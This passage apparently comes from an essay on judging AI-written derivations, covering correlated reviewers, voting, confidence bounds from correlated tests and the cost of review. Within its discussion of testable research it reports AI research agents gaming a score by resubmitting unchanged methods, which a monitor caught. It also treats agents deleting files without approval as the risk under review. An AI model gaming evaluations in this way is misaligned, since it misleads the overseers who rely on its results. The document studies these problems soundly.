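To see how many reviews this might take, suppose again that 20% of the arguments are flawed and each review passes 95% of the valid ones. Before any review, the odds that an argument is flawed are 1 to 4. If the reviews are independent, each one the argument passes multiplies these odds by the miss rate divided by 0.95.

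| Independent reviews passed | Chance of a flaw if the miss rate is 20% | Chance of a flaw if the miss rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.23% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 3.8% |
| 13 | far below 0.1% | 0.06% |

Four reviews are enough at a miss rate of 20%, but a miss rate of 60% requires thirteen. If the reviews are fully correlated, so that every reviewer passes and rejects the same arguments, the chance of a flaw stays at 5.0% or 13.6% respectively after the first review, however many people sign.

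Even a small blind spot shared by all reviewers can keep the chance of a flaw above the ceiling. Suppose a fifth of arguments are flawed, and one in twenty of those has a flaw that no reviewer would notice. Then 1% of all arguments are flawed but pass every review, and more reviews of the same kind can't bring the chance that an accepted argument is flawed below about 1.2%.

AI reviewers share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. If every pair of n judges has the same error correlation ρ, the group counts as roughly n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. At ρ = 0.206, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than five. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time,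 while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers can be less accurate than asking it once. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) explains that voting helps when the model makes random slips but reinforces the error when it consistently misapplies a rule. In one test of checking mathematical solutions, voting lowered a model's score from 76% to 32%.

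Using different kinds of check is more promising. *Theoria* (2026) compared three ways of checking reasoning. At least one method made an error on 15 problems, but for 13 of those, at least one other method was right. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, more than two reviews by the same model. The reviewing models also differed in ability, so the gain may not come from independence alone.

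### No failures in 3,000 tests

Now suppose that the AI system writes another derivation, this time about how often the agents delete something without approval:

1. The agents had no failures in 3,000 tests.
2. If they failed 0.1% of the time, the chance of no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0497.
3. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely.
4. So the failure rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

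The arithmetic is right, and this is a standard way to calculate such a bound. Someone who checks each line with a calculator will find nothing wrong, and a program like Lean could verify the calculation.

A reviewer would do better to ask whether the derivation would change if all 3,000 tests were copies of one test. It wouldn't, because it uses only the number of tests. But if the system always responds in the same way, running one test 3,000 times shows no more than running it once. The derivation must therefore depend on the unstated premise that the tests are independent.

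The engineer can then ask where the tests came from. Suppose there are 300 scenarios, each in ten versions with different file names and times. If all ten versions of a scenario always pass or fail together, there are effectively only 300 tests. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, the 95% bound is about 1%, ten times higher than the derivation claimed. For a company whose agents make 100,000 deletion requests a year, this raises the bound from 100 failures a year to about 1,000.

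The correct bound may lie in between. The formula for correlated judges also works roughly for correlated tests. If the versions of a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 tests count as about 1,070 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.28%. But the engineer can't estimate the correlation from these results, because there are no failures to compare. Without other evidence, she should use a bound near 1% or ask for 2,700 new scenarios. Even then, the bound applies to real use only if the scenarios resemble it.

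Researchers make this kind of mistake with their own data too. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), one result about AI code review disappeared after a correction for clustered data. The paper also notes that a second AI model agreed with all 40 of the judgments it rechecked, but that this shows only that the rate of disagreement is below about 7%. The two models may also share errors.

### Grounds for a challenge, and the forms it can take

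The table lists some good grounds for challenging a derivation.

| Ground | Example | A suitable challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported premise | The derivation assumes that the permission rules are up to date | Compare them with the servers' current settings |
| Omitted case | Nobody has considered an agent with no supervisor | Search for a counterexample |
| Surprising conclusion | The agents supposedly can't delete backups, but one did last year | Find out which premise or step the old case contradicts |
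| No outcome test | Nobody would notice a mistake until a backup was gone | Formalize the argument, or create a safe test |
| Shared source | One AI system wrote both the derivation and the review | Have someone else derive the result from the premises |

Most of these factors make an undetected flaw more likely. The lack of an outcome test mainly increases the harm a flaw does, since the flaw can go uncorrected for longer.

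A surprising conclusion is a good reason to challenge a derivation, even if the reader can't find a suspicious step. Suppose convincing arguments turn up five times as often for true conclusions as for false ones. If a conclusion had a 5% chance of being true beforehand, a convincing argument raises that to only about 21%.

Re-derivation means working out the answer again from the premises without using the original steps. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, recommend fixing the exact claim before any checking starts. Each tool should then express that claim afresh and never translate another tool's version, since one misreading could otherwise spread to every tool. If a claim is ambiguous in a way that matters, Eigner, Süli and Hollós check both readings separately. In their small example, one reading was provable and the other was false. The same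 could easily happen with "No deletion without a person's approval", depending on what counts as approval.

Searching for a counterexample often takes less work than checking each step of a derivation, and finding one shows that the claim is false. Finding none is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if one existed. For example, testing a claim on ten ordinary agents, all with supervisors, is little evidence that it holds for an agent without one.

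Formalization can expose a missing premise, but it usually takes more work. Eigner and colleagues also suggest changing one assumption or number at a time and rerunning the check. If the check still passes after a change that ought to matter, the argument didn't depend on that assumption or number. The question about 3,000 copies of one test works this way.

It usually makes sense to begin with the easiest challenges. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes in its model that early checking finds the obvious errors, while deeper checking takes more work, such as repeating a calculation or consulting an expert. But the engineer shouldn't stop at the easy challenges if a deeper check is worth the effort under the rule.

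### When a test can replace the argument

Sometimes a reviewer can test a conclusion and hardly needs to judge the argument for it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that did research with testable conclusions in August 2026. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, in smaller AI models. They proposed training methods, tried them, and used the scores to improve their next attempts.

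The researchers judged each agent's method by test results, not by the agent's explanation of why it should work. They chose three to five tests for each kind of behavior in advance, kept a further test hidden from the agents, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviors, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced people, covering seven of the ten behaviors, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

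Choosing the tests in advance doesn't prevent every abuse, which is one more reason to keep a hidden test. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation.

These results support a claim like "this training method reduces deception on these tests" without anyone needing to trust the agents' reasoning. They don't establish that the trained model is safe. Chen and colleagues say the tests are only proxies for bad behavior in real use, and that they didn't examine whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Anyone who concludes from the test results that a model is safe to deploy still needs an argument for that step, and a reviewer can challenge that argument on any of the grounds above.

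The engineer can use outcome tests for part of her problem. She could create an agent with no supervisor on a test server and have it try to delete a worthless file. If the agent deletes it without approval, she can refuse to sign without first finding the faulty line in the derivation.

### The case against challenging everything

The most obvious problem with challenging every AI derivation is time. Eigner and colleagues point out that human referees couldn't read OpenAI's October collection, which they count as 719 manuscripts, in any reasonable time. At one week per manuscript, a single referee would need about 14 years. They propose leaving most checks to software and reserving people for four kinds of decision: what to claim, how to read ambiguous claims, what to do when a claim and its check don't match, and how to settle borderline questions about who contributed what.

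Giving reviewers too much to check can also make their reviews worse. Bowkis and colleagues expect people who have to review a lot of AI research quickly to catch fewer mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for 40 derivations, a fifth of which are flawed. Eight inform decisions where a flaw would cost $10 million, and the other 32 inform decisions where it would cost $10,000. If she spends an hour on each derivation and misses 60% of the flawed ones, the expected loss is about $9.6 million. If she spends five hours on each of the eight important ones, misses 20% of the flawed ones among them, and accepts the other 32 unread, the expected loss is about $3.3 million.

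More reviews also produce more false objections. If each review passes 95% of valid arguments, four independent reviews will raise at least one objection to about 19% of them, and thirteen will do so for about 49%. Somebody has to answer these objections, and some will be as plausible as the one to Chapter 6 of OpenAI's August results, which rested on a missing bar in a formula. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), how many votes a committee should require depends on the reviewers' patterns of error and on which mistake is worse. A committee might stop a dangerous deployment after one objection but require two to stop a routine change.

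Delay can do harm as well. If the agents would repair damaged backups that people don't have time to fix, each week of review leaves those files at risk. The engineer should weigh that harm when deciding how much to check, but she shouldn't treat her colleagues' impatience as equivalent. Gao reports that some philosophers think time pressure can lower the standard for settling on a belief. This is most plausible when waiting would itself do harm, as it can for a doctor whose patient needs treatment now. If waiting until tomorrow only means that the agents start work a day later, the engineer has time to look at the list of supervisors.
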